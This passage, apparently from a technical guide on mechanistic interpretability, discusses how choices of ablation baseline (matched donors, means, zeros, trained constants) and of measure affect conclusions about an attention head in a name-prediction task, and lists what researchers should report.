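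Matched donors can test whether the head carries the name. When the donor has the names exchanged, the logit difference changes from 3.5 to −0.5, so the model favours the wrong name. But exchanging "Mary" and "John" also exchanges a female name for a male one. A head that signals only the gender of the right answer, and so adds 2 to the logit of whichever name fits, would give the same result. The donor "John and Alice ... John", from Heimersheim and Nanda's list for this task, distinguishes the two possibilities. With it, a gender head still adds 2 to "Mary" and the logit difference stays at 3.5. A head that carries the name adds 2 to "Alice" instead, and the difference falls to 1.5. The donors must also show whether a head signals the name or only its position, as the earlier table of five donors illustrates.

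The best constant, found by training, tests whether the model could do without the head. Its gap of 0.11 means that the model would still choose well, giving the right name a probability of 81% instead of 96%. But this result assumes that something still adds 4.83 to both names. The model can do without the head's information about which name is right, but it still needs the constant part of the head's output. An engineer who plans to delete the head without adding a fixed bias in its place should therefore use the gap of 0.90.

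The mean is nearly as good as the best constant here, but Li and Janson found a much bigger gap for typical components of GPT-2 small. A small gap for one head also doesn't show that the gap will be small when several heads are removed together. In a real model, the trained constant may activate a mechanism that is normally unused. The experimenter should therefore check that later neurons stay within their usual ranges, although this check can miss unusual combinations of activations.

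### What to report

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. The results in earlier sections suggest what a precise description has to include:

- What the experimenter replaced: a component's whole output or a single connection, at which token positions, and whether the first position kept its normal value.
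- For a mean, the reference prompts and their number, whether they include the prompt under test, and whether each position has its own average.
- For a donor, how the experimenter chose it, how many donors each prompt has, and whether components ablated together share one.
- For a trained constant, the starting value, the loss it minimises and the amount of training.
- The direction of the test: ablating during a normal run or restoring values during a run on a donor prompt.
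- The measure, whether it compares the output with the intact model or with the right answer, and what 0% and 100% stand for.
- The spread of results across prompts, and the result for random components or sets of the same size.

Running a second baseline takes little extra work and is often informative. If zero ablation does far more damage than mean ablation, the component's constant output is the first thing to investigate, although zeros could also cause the extra damage by putting the network in an unfamiliar state.

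Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures for every experiment and keeping them in one table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each measure. They also advise checking the two logits behind any change in logit difference. They regard agreement between measures as stronger evidence than any one measure.

These measures can agree and still be wrong, because they all come from the same ablated runs and share any distortion that the baseline causes. Geng and colleagues compared KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference on circuits from the four search methods. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%), all three measures ranked the worse-behaving circuit higher.

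The donor can also make a measure insensitive. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name with the other name, which reduced the original right answer's probability to 0.03. Restoring a head that works against the right answer could then lower the probability by at most 0.03. They therefore missed head 11.10, a negative name mover, when they measured probability, but detected it with the logit difference. With three unrelated names in the donor, the probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither of the two negative name movers by measuring it.

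Researchers should report a circuit's score alongside its size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. If researchers used a search to choose the circuit, they should also test it on prompts and baselines that the search did not use. The commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* who proposed an adversarial test also suggested ablating components stochastically instead of replacing all of them completely.

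Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment, so the conclusion should specify those prompts. For the constructed head, a complete report of the mean-ablation result might read: "We replaced the head's output at the last token with its average at that position over 200 two-name prompts, half with 'Mary' as the answer and half with 'John'. On 200 other prompts of the same kind, the average KL divergence from the intact model was 0.12. With zeros instead of the average, it was 0.90." These results show that the head's output matters a great deal on these prompts, and that most of the effect does not depend on which name is right.
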